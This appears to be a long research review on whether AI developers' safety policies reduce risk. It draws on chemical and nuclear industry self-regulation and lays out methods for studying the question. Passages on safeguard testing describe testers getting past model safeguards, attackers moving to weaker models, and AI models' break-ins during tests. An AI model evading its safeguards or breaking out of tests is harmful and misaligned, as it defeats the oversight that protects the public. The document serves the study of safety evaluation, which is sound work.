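The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same four companies had the best grades for their frameworks, from B- to C-. A company can weaken its commitments and still get one of the best grades because the grades compare it with a standard and with other companies, not with its own past commitments.

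### Scores and risk

A high mark from SaferAI is good evidence that a company has made specific promises in public. Such promises give outsiders something to check, as xAI's numerical limit on lying did. A low silent revision rate also helps outsiders, because they can follow what the company is promising now.

Neither measure shows that a safeguard works or that the company uses it. SaferAI writes that raising the typical policy to the level of the best existing practices could substantially improve safety, assuming that better policies go with lower risk. Nobody has tested that assumption, and comparing scores with accidents would not test it fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, but their models are also among the most capable, and companies with such models have more reason to write detailed policies and more ways for a test to go wrong.

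For the same reason, Cohere's score of 8% doesn't show that it is more dangerous than Anthropic. The scores leave out how capable a company's models are, and a weak model with a poor policy may endanger fewer people than a powerful one with a good policy.

The marks are more useful for tracking a single company over time. If SaferAI applied the same criteria to Anthropic's current policy, the individual marks would show which promises had weakened since version 2.2. METR's staff inside Anthropic could then check whether the company's practices had weakened too.

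## What do studies of voluntary safety programmes in other industries show?

Nobody has linked AI companies' policies to a lower rate of accidents, but researchers have looked for such links in other industries. They have most closely studied Responsible Care, a programme American chemical manufacturers began in 1989. Its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies and may have polluted more because they joined, but they may have had fewer serious accidents.

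### What the chemical companies promised

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to take part.

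Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

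### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

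The companies that joined the programme were already dirtier than their peers, and they improved more slowly. After it started, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to real progress that the programme had probably not caused.

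The evidence that membership slowed companies' progress is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, members' slower progress relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had failed to help than that it had done harm.

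Companies also chose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members is unreliable. A company that finds pollution hard to reduce might join to get help, and would have lagged behind with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by using influences on membership that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would cost the company less because it would have to do some of the work anyway, but its plant in Louisiana would be no cleaner as a result. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

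Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests, and an increase of 7–9% in several. The size of the harm therefore depends on the sample and the method, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

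King and Lenox suggest that joining could lead a company to put less effort into cutting pollution. Membership gives it a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones, so campaigners and the public put less pressure on it.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists got a much more encouraging result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same period. The study counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

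Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But members also tended to run more dangerous plants. After adjusting for this and for companies' choice to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

That figure is hard to believe, because it implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also show that the effect was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller estimate is more plausible,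 although matching can't correct for differences the data don't record. Even that reduction would save about $180 million a year.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that either only the early members improved or the rest of the industry caught up.

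Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the programme's different results for accidents and pollution to what each costs the company. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and a company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little from it because the law did not restrict many of the chemicals. On this account, the programme worked where improvement was already in members' own interest.

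### Outside checks and a better reputation

Members were supposed to share their environmental and safety policies with the public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of their plants and asked nine questions about these policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to provide the information.

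From 2005, members had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Many critics had wanted this reform, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, which could be orderly even if its targets were very modest.

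Certification has looked more useful in some studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also uses independent auditors. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which companies improved after adopting it.

Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and tracked the share prices of other companies in the same line of business for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut those prices by about 0.3%. The loss rose to 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible once Responsible Care existed. Barnett and King found no sign that the loss shrank simply because investors were forgetting Bhopal.

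They think better communication is the most likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response to accidents. The programme also had support outside the industry. A defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) noted that a world summit in Johannesburg had just recognised it as a leading initiative. But if one company's accident no longer hurts the others, they have less reason to make that company improve. A programme that protects reputations without reducing harm can therefore weaken the pressure that led companies to create it.

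### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its founding chairman said the accident had made every operator "a hostage of each other licensee", because another accident anywhere could damage them all.

INPO has much stronger enforcement than Responsible Care had. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, and a bad assessment can raise an operator's insurance costs. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

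Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but his evidence lacks a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Government oversight also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and this could have caused much of the improvement.

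Nuclear operators also had the advantage that government regulation limited competition between them. An operator that shared a safety lesson or shut down for repairs was therefore unlikely to lose customers to another member.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme set numerical targets, but companies faced no penalty for missing them. Because the baseline was 1988, reductions that companies had made before the launch also counted towards the targets.

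Economists still disagree about whether the programme worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two studies that found such programmes quite effective and three that found them ineffective at best. The results may differ partly because researchers measure pollution differently. One of the unfavourable studies weighted emissions by their danger to health and found that participants in several key industries had done no better than other companies. A factory that eliminates 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and adds 10 pounds of a potent poison cuts its total releases by 990 pounds but may become more dangerous.

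Some governments give companies a stronger reason to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a company with a "clean" certificate can delay inspections and possible fines. They write that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to get companies to join.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

| | Responsible Care | INPO | 33/50 | AI developers in 2026 |
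|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Insurance costs; regulator can close a plant | None | Fines under some laws |
| **Outside checks** | Auditors from 2005 | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Public register of companies' own reports | A few evaluators, mostly by invitation |
| **Threat of regulation** | Fear of new laws after Bhopal | Strong regulator already in place | Weak | Strong in California, uncertain in Congress |
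| **Shared exposure to accidents** | High after Bhopal | High | Low | Growing |
| **Result** | No fall in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents | Probably safer plants, but no comparison group | Disputed | Unknown |

Three programmes can't show which condition matters most, especially since INPO had all four. But Responsible Care had shared exposure and a threat of regulation, and these were not enough to reduce pollution. Adding auditors did not measurably help. King and Lenox proposed that such programmes need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. INPO fits that idea best, because a regulator could act on what the inspectors found.

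An incident at one AI developer can now have some consequences for the others. After the Hugging Face attack, politicians proposed rules for the whole industry. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and a company can hope to win customers while a rival deals with an accident. Karnofsky similarly claims that some developers would treat another's pause as an opportunity.

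Outside checks on AI companies are improving faster than the sanctions. METR's staff inside Anthropic are informed outsiders, but they are there by invitation and can't punish the company. No American regulator can shut down a dangerous AI operation the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a dangerous nuclear plant, although Amodei has proposed a law that would let the authorities stop training. The audits that Illinois will require look similar to Responsible Care's certificates, since they mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such audits may achieve little unless someone also sets demanding targets.

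The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful lesson for AI. Developers have their own reasons to stop people from stealing their models, and Anthropic's newer weapons filters are cheap to run. A voluntary policy could plausibly speed up this kind of work. A long pause is more like the pollution case, because the company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people.

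The comparison with AI is limited because economists could study thousands of chemical plants, many of them outside the programme, while only twelve AI companies had published policies by the end of 2025. If serious accidents were as rare at those companies as at chemical plants outside Responsible Care, the twelve together would have about one every seven years. Researchers could not detect even a large improvement from so few accidents.

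Chemical companies also had to report their emissions in pounds, and researchers could weight those pounds by toxicity. AI has no agreed equivalent. The number of break-ins during tests is a poor measure of the risk of a biological attack, and the catastrophes that the policies are meant to prevent have not happened.

AI hazards also change faster. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for a decade, and a reactor stays much the same for years. An AI developer can release a model with new dangerous abilities within months of the last one, so a safeguard that worked well in one year's study may be inadequate for the next year's models.

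## How could a study tell whether the policies reduce risk?

To find out how much a company's responsible scaling policy lowers risk, a researcher would have to compare the world we have with one in which the company never adopted the policy. Nobody can observe that other world, so every study has to estimate it from evidence such as companies without a policy, the same company in earlier years, or expert judgement.

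Researchers have little to work with in AI. Only twelve companies had published a policy by the end of 2025, and they chose to take part, as the members of Responsible Care did. The policies also keep changing. A study that treated every version of Anthropic's policy since 2023 as the same policy would miss that the company had dropped a promise to pause. The worst harms are also too rare for researchers to measure a policy's effect just by counting them.

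### How long would we have to wait?

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year if the policies do nothing and 0.5% if they work (the numbers are invented). A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99% if they do nothing and 99.5% if they work. Each quiet year favours "they work" by a factor of 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. For the record to favour it by ten to one, the number of quiet years has to be:

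ln 10 ÷ ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 457

Three quiet years, roughly the time since Anthropic adopted its policy, give a factor of 1.015, which is practically no evidence.

A catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either. It would be twice as likely if the policies did nothing as if they worked, so someone who had been 80% sure that they worked would still be 67% sure afterwards.

Aviation has a similar problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours. Manufacturers therefore test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft.

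Lesser incidents are much easier to study. Suppose the expected number of break-ins by AI models fell from 20 a year to 10. Researchers would then count about 40 in the two years before the change and about 20 in the two years after. If the incidents are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(40 + 20), or about 7.7. The fall of 20 is 2.6 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that big only about 1% of the time. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because incidents come in clusters, such as when one faulty test set-up leads to several break-ins.

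This calculation works only if reporting stays the same. If companies reported half of their incidents before the change and all of them afterwards, they would report 20 in each period even though the true number had halved from 40 to 20. Reporting will probably change, because a good policy makes a company look harder for incidents and California now requires reports of the most serious ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

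A researcher could reduce the problem by counting only incidents that someone outside the company would notice anyway, such as a break-in at another firm. That leaves fewer incidents to count, and a fall in break-ins may be weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack.

### Comparing companies that influence each other

The usual way to study a policy that only some companies adopt is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much the adopter and a similar company without the policy changed over the same period, then subtracts the second change from the first. This works if the two companies would have changed equally without the policy and if the policy affects only the company that adopts it.

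The designers of responsible scaling policies hoped that the policies would affect other companies too. In this invented example, an outside tester scores two developers' safeguards out of 100.

| | Before | After | After, if nobody had adopted the policy | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopter** | 40 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| **Imitator** | 40 | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The adopter gained 30 points and the imitator 20, so the comparison gives an effect of 10 points. But the policy actually raised the adopter's score by 25 points and the imitator's by 15. If the race to the top had fully succeeded, with the imitator copying everything and also reaching 70, the policy would have done more good, but the comparison would have given an effect of zero.

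A study can also overstate a policy's effect. Suppose each company's models are involved in 20 cases of misuse a year, and the adopter's new safeguards drive the attackers behind ten of its cases to the other company. The adopter then has 10 cases and the other company has 30. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the policy prevented 20 cases, although the total is still 40.

An attacker blocked by one model can switch to another with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on the safeguards of four leading models. The estimated cost of reliably getting past them was more than 100 times as high for the strongest as for the weakest. FAR.AI expects that attackers refused by one model will try several others. It hasn't measured how often this happens, but the expectation is reasonable when the differences are so large.

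Counting misuse across the whole industry would avoid both errors. It would also leave the researcher with no company to use for comparison.

The small number of developers also limits what a study can show. A permutation test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if the label "adopter" were assigned at random. With four developers and one adopter, there are only four possible assignments. Even if the adopter improved far more than the other three, a random assignment would pick the most improved company one time in four, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. Reaching the usual standard of 0.05 with a single adopter would take 20 developers.

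Zhu faced a similar limit when comparing eight policy revisions, three of which companies had explained in prose and five in itemised lists. Eight revisions can be split into groups of three and five in 56 ways, enough for a low p-value in principle, but the gap of eight percentage points between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

FAR.AI's results are weak evidence that the policies reduce risk. The two models that withstood every attack came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies whose written policies SaferAI rated highest. But four companies form six possible pairs, so the same two would lead both rankings by chance one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI might also have invested heavily in safeguards without a policy.

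### Looking for a jump at a known date

An event study looks for a sudden change around a particular date, so it doesn't need to compare companies. The obvious dates to use are those of threshold announcements, such as Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's that July. A researcher could measure each month how well each company's models resist dangerous requests and check whether the score jumps by more than the earlier trend would predict.

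Comparing outcomes before and after a policy event can give a misleading estimate of its effect. Companies tend to announce new safeguards together with a new model, so the model itself may account for a sudden change. They also prepare in advance, as Anthropic did with its weapons filters, so a study that treated the activation date as the start would miss some of the improvement. In August 2026, only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that its Astra model might be "Critical". No statistical method can separate the effects of two events that close together from only one such pair.

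A better study would compare different threats within one company. If Claude's resistance to the weapons requests that the ASL-3 filters target had risen from 50 to 90 points in the months around their activation, while its resistance to requests for help with fraud had risen from 50 to 55, general improvement in Anthropic's models could explain only about 5 of the 40 points. This is because competitors, new laws and better training methods would mostly affect both scores.

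This design also has a weakness, because Anthropic may have cared more about weapons than fraud even without a policy. But it needs only one company and one set of tests, and older models could supply the "before" scores if the company has kept them. A general trend in the industry would also be unlikely to produce such a result. I expect we would learn more from this design than from any comparison of twelve policies.

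### Testing the safeguards again and again

Event studies depend on consistent outside tests. The longest series probably belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The work took minutes for one model and several hours for the other, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

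That is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, though the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The gain isn't evidence for any particular policy, because readers can't match it to a company's commitments. The institute aimed to describe trends and deliberately did not compare developers.

A study of the policies would have to publish results by company and date, and keep the test equally hard over time. That is difficult because attackers learn from one another and companies patch the weaknesses that testers find. To address this, the same team could attack an old model and a new one in the same month. If the new one takes much longer to break, better safeguards are the likely reason, since the attackers' skills are the same for both.

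Testers also have to know which version they are testing. In 2026 the institute found a way around the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A published score can therefore describe different safeguards from the ones customers received.

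These tests measure how hard it is to get a forbidden answer, while a randomised trial can measure what people are able to do with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an eight-week trial that the non-profit Active Site ran with 153 novices. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Active Site had some of the models' biological safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed all three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

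The trial found no sign that the models helped, but it couldn't rule out a moderate effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. Companies have also released far more capable models since mid-2025.

A study's result also depends on the task it tests. When the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. But a model may help people a great deal with planning and very little with the laboratory work itself.

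The most useful change for studying the policies would be to add a third group that uses the same models with their safeguards on. The difference between novices' results with the safeguards off and on would measure how much help the safeguards block. In Active Site's trial, the models didn't improve novices' results even with safeguards off, so adding a third group would have revealed nothing about the safeguards. The experiment is worth running only with models that clearly help novices.

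### Tracing how a safeguard came about

Researchers can use process tracing to investigate why a company built the safeguard, which even a perfect test can't show. They reconstruct a single decision from documents and interviews. To do this, they write down the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and then look for it.

If the policy caused Anthropic to build its weapons filters, budget requests from before May 2025 should give the coming ASL-3 requirement as the reason for hiring engineers. If the cause was fear of lawsuits or a request from a large customer, that reason should appear in the early documents instead, and the policy should appear only later, when the company explained its decision to the public.

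How much such a document proves depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose a researcher starts out undecided and thinks there is a 60% chance of finding the budget request if the policy was the cause and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Finding it would raise the probability that the policy was the cause from 50% to 86%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 31%. These figures are guesses, but writing them down before opening the files keeps the researcher from treating whatever turns up as decisive.

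Karnofsky's account of the filters is a first step. In a proper study, researchers would interview the people who opposed the filters as well as those who pushed for them, and check their memories against messages from the time. They would also look at safeguards the company considered and rejected, since a policy has little effect if it leads the company to adopt only safeguards that few people opposed.

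Employees may cite a policy to help win an argument they would have won without it. Checking the order of events can help detect this. It helped with the research runs that OpenAI stopped before it had the alarming results about Astra, because those results could not have prompted the decision. The method works with a single company, which is a great advantage, but getting access to company records is the main obstacle.

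### Asking forecasters

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the risk in worlds that nobody can observe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

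| Scenario | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, plus company safeguards and legally required screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, the two protections together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The published summary doesn't give the companies' share of that reduction, and the screening would be a legal requirement on a different industry. The survey also didn't cover whether companies would have adopted the safeguards without a policy.

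A follow-up could ask experts separately how much company safeguards lower the risk and how much the policies raise the chance that companies have them. Suppose experts estimate that the risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.8% with them, and that the policies raise the chance of having them from 40% to 60%. The policies would then lower the risk by 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.09 percentage points. Separate estimates would show whether experts disagree about the safeguards or about the policies' influence on companies. Process tracing could help resolve disagreement about the policies' influence.

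The forecasts deserve only moderate trust. In the 2025 survey, most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Before Active Site's trial, by contrast, a different group greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed. Their median forecast was 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, with 16%.

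Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on a written test and overestimated what novices could do with it in a laboratory. Forecasting the policies' effect requires both kinds of judgement.

Estimates of the final risk also varied 200-fold across the middle half of answers in the second survey, from 0.005% to 1%. After seeing the trial's result, 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median among those who answered twice fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and Parry and colleagues found that the range became notably narrower. This suggests that researchers can use forecasts to find out which experiments are worth funding, by asking people in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk.

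### Calculating the risk from its parts

Researchers can use a quantitative model to estimate the risk from AI, roughly as engineers do for aircraft. Murray and colleagues point out that companies' policies set thresholds for what an AI model can do, while risk also depends on who attacks, how often, and how much damage they cause. In the method they developed at SaferAI, researchers break an attack into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and ask experts how a given score on a capability test would change each step. They then combine the answers in thousands of simulated years. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

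At its simplest, the model multiplies four numbers. The ones below are invented.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI help** | 100 | 2 | 1% | $50 million | $100 million |
| **AI without safeguards** | 150 | 3 | 2% | $50 million | $450 million |
| **Safeguards the company would have built anyway** | 125 | 2.4 | 1.6% | $50 million | $240 million |
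| **Safeguards built under the policy** | 110 | 2 | 1.2% | $50 million | $132 million |

The policy's effect is the difference between the last two rows, $108 million a year. Comparing the policy's safeguards with no safeguards gives $318 million, which overstates the effect about threefold. A company's own report would naturally make this comparison, because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the policy.

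Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out how to turn the results of a safeguard test into numbers like these. A hypothetical developer has testers try to get past the safeguards and records how long they take to get each dangerous answer. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, and how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer then calculates the risk without its model, with the model but no safeguards, and with the safeguards in place.

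The protection safeguards provide depends on how the delay they cause compares with the time the model saves. If an unprotected model would save an attacker six months and evading the safeguards takes two, the attacker still gains four months. Clymer and colleagues also have the testers continue after release, so that the developer can respond before the estimated risk passes its limit. A researcher could use the same running estimate to see how risk changes when a policy does.

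Errors in the calculation's inputs multiply. If each of the first three numbers in a row could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of eight. The errors also tend to be correlated, because a model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others. But most current risk models treat the steps as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts.

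They also point out that a risk model covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, so its total is often a lower bound on the risk. They add that as attackers come to use AI routinely, data on attacks without it will become harder to find, so the first row of the table will get less reliable every year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the complex settings in which people use AI are hard to reproduce in evaluations, which makes it hard to estimate real harm from a test score.

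Researchers can't validate a whole model of this kind against catastrophes that haven't happened, but they can check its parts, for example by comparing the assumed success rate of novices with the result of a randomised trial. They can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models might estimate the policy's effect at $50 million and $500 million, but if both rank weapons filters above better account checks, a company still learns which to do first. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of scarce experts. I would avoid that in a study of AI companies' policies, because the study might end up using a company's own model to assess that company.

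### Harms to count on the other side

Responsible scaling policies could raise risk as well as reduce it. A study that looked only at safeguards would find only the benefits, so a fair estimate has to subtract any increase in risk that the policies cause.

A policy may speed up racing by reassuring investors, employees and officials enough for a company to develop dangerous capabilities sooner, and rivals may speed up in response. For example, dangerous models might otherwise exist for the last four of the next five years, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of those four. If the policy cuts the yearly chance to 0.8% but brings the models forward by a year, the total risk over the five years is still about 3.9%, because the extra year of exposure cancels the 20% cut in yearly risk. A study could measure the time between a company's major releases and ask investors and rivals what they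 would have done without the policy, but the answers would be rough.

Policies may also draw attention away from threats they don't list. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policies almost no marks for looking for such threats. To see whether this matters in practice, researchers could ask outsiders to list a broad range of threats before the study begins, then record how much time the company's safety staff spend on each. The weapons team could double through hiring without taking staff from other teams, but if its new members came from the fraud team, the earlier comparison between threats would exaggerate the policy's benefit, because fraud protection would have got worse.

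Displacing regulation is the hardest of these harms to measure and might be the largest. If a law would halve a yearly risk of 1%, and lawmakers delay it for two years because companies seem to be handling the problem, the delay adds about one percentage point of risk. A policy that lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points would need ten years to make up for that. The policies' effect on regulation could also be positive, as it seems to have been in California and New York. Process tracing suits this question too, using lawmakers' drafts and correspondence instead of company files.

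Companies might also weaken their standards together. According to the same SaferAI assessment, several of them measure risk relative to competitors. If every company's standard is to be no worse than the others, they can all get worse and still pass their own tests. A study that only compared companies with each other would miss this, so at least one measure has to be absolute, such as how many hours a fixed team takes to get past the safeguards.

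### Which studies should come first?

The table ranks the designs from 1 (best) to 6. The rankings are a judgement, and they assume that researchers get somewhat more access than they have now.

| Design | Feasibility | How much it would settle | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated safeguard tests** | 1 | 2 | Are the safeguards getting stronger? |
| **Expert forecasts** | 2 | 5 | What do informed people expect, and which evidence would change their minds? |
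| **Event studies** | 3 | 4 | Did anything change when a threshold took effect? |
| **Risk models** | 4 | 3 | How much harm would a given safeguard prevent? |
| **Process tracing** | 5 | 1 | Did the policy cause the safeguard? |
| **Difference-in-differences between companies** | 6 | 6 | Did adopters improve more than others? |

Safeguard tests are the easiest studies to do because government and independent testers already run them. They would answer more questions if testers published comparable results for each company, kept old models for retesting and confirmed which version customers get. Forecasts are easy to collect, but they summarise opinion and can't replace the evidence that forecasters lack.

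We would learn the most from process tracing, because the policy's influence on the company is the link we know least about, and every other design has to assume something about it. But process tracing needs the cooperation of companies that may not like the findings. Difference-in-differences is the least feasible design, and we would learn the least from it. With a dozen AI companies that copy one another, its estimate would probably not be credible.

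The best single project would estimate how much a company's policy changed one safeguard and how much that change reduced risk. Anthropic's weapons filters are a good candidate because much about them is already public. Researchers would use internal records to estimate what Anthropic would have built without its policy, have outsiders test both that weaker version and the real one, and put the two results into a risk model. They would then repeat this for a safeguard that Anthropic decided not to build.

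## What information would such research need?

A study of Anthropic's weapons filters would need records of how the company decided to build them, and very few outsiders can see those records. But researchers have far more information than they had a year ago. The table lists the main sources as of December 2026.

| Source | Who can see it | What it could help to test |
|---|---|---|
| **Archived policies** | Anyone | Do changes at one company spread to others or into law? |
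| **Risk Reports** | Anyone, with redactions | Does the company follow its policy, and how much risk remains? |
| **Frontier Safety Roadmap** | Anyone, with redactions | Do public goals change what the company does? |
| **Incident reports** | Varies | Do the safeguards prevent harm? |
| **Reports to regulators** | Officials | How do companies' practices compare? |
| **Whistleblower disclosures** | Often only the company or a regulator | Does the company break its own rules? |
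| **Stock-market filings** | Anyone | Do its business plans match its policy? |
| **Embedded evaluators' findings** | Anyone, once published | Did the policy cause a particular decision? |

### Archived policies

Zhu has collected 43 policy texts from the twelve companies, along with nine related documents. Each file has a digital fingerprint, so anyone can tell whether a copy has changed. Three known versions are missing because Zhu could not retrieve them. The archive is reliable evidence of what companies promised and when, but not of what they did.

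The documents with legal force can be harder to trace. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law, has a changelog describing four versions. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers have to trust its description of the changes. Anthropic could easily fix this by reposting the earlier versions.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first two Risk Reports in February and August 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires one every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where its practices departed from the previous report and which Roadmap goals it missed. Researchers can use these disclosures to check each report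 against the one before.

The August report revealed a serious gap in the weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had previously missed the gap and that it raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

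A study that assumed the filters covered all of Claude's traffic from May 2025 would have been wrong, and no outsider could have known this until August. The disclosure is credible because it embarrasses Anthropic, but it also shows that a company's description of its own safeguards can be wrong for a long time.

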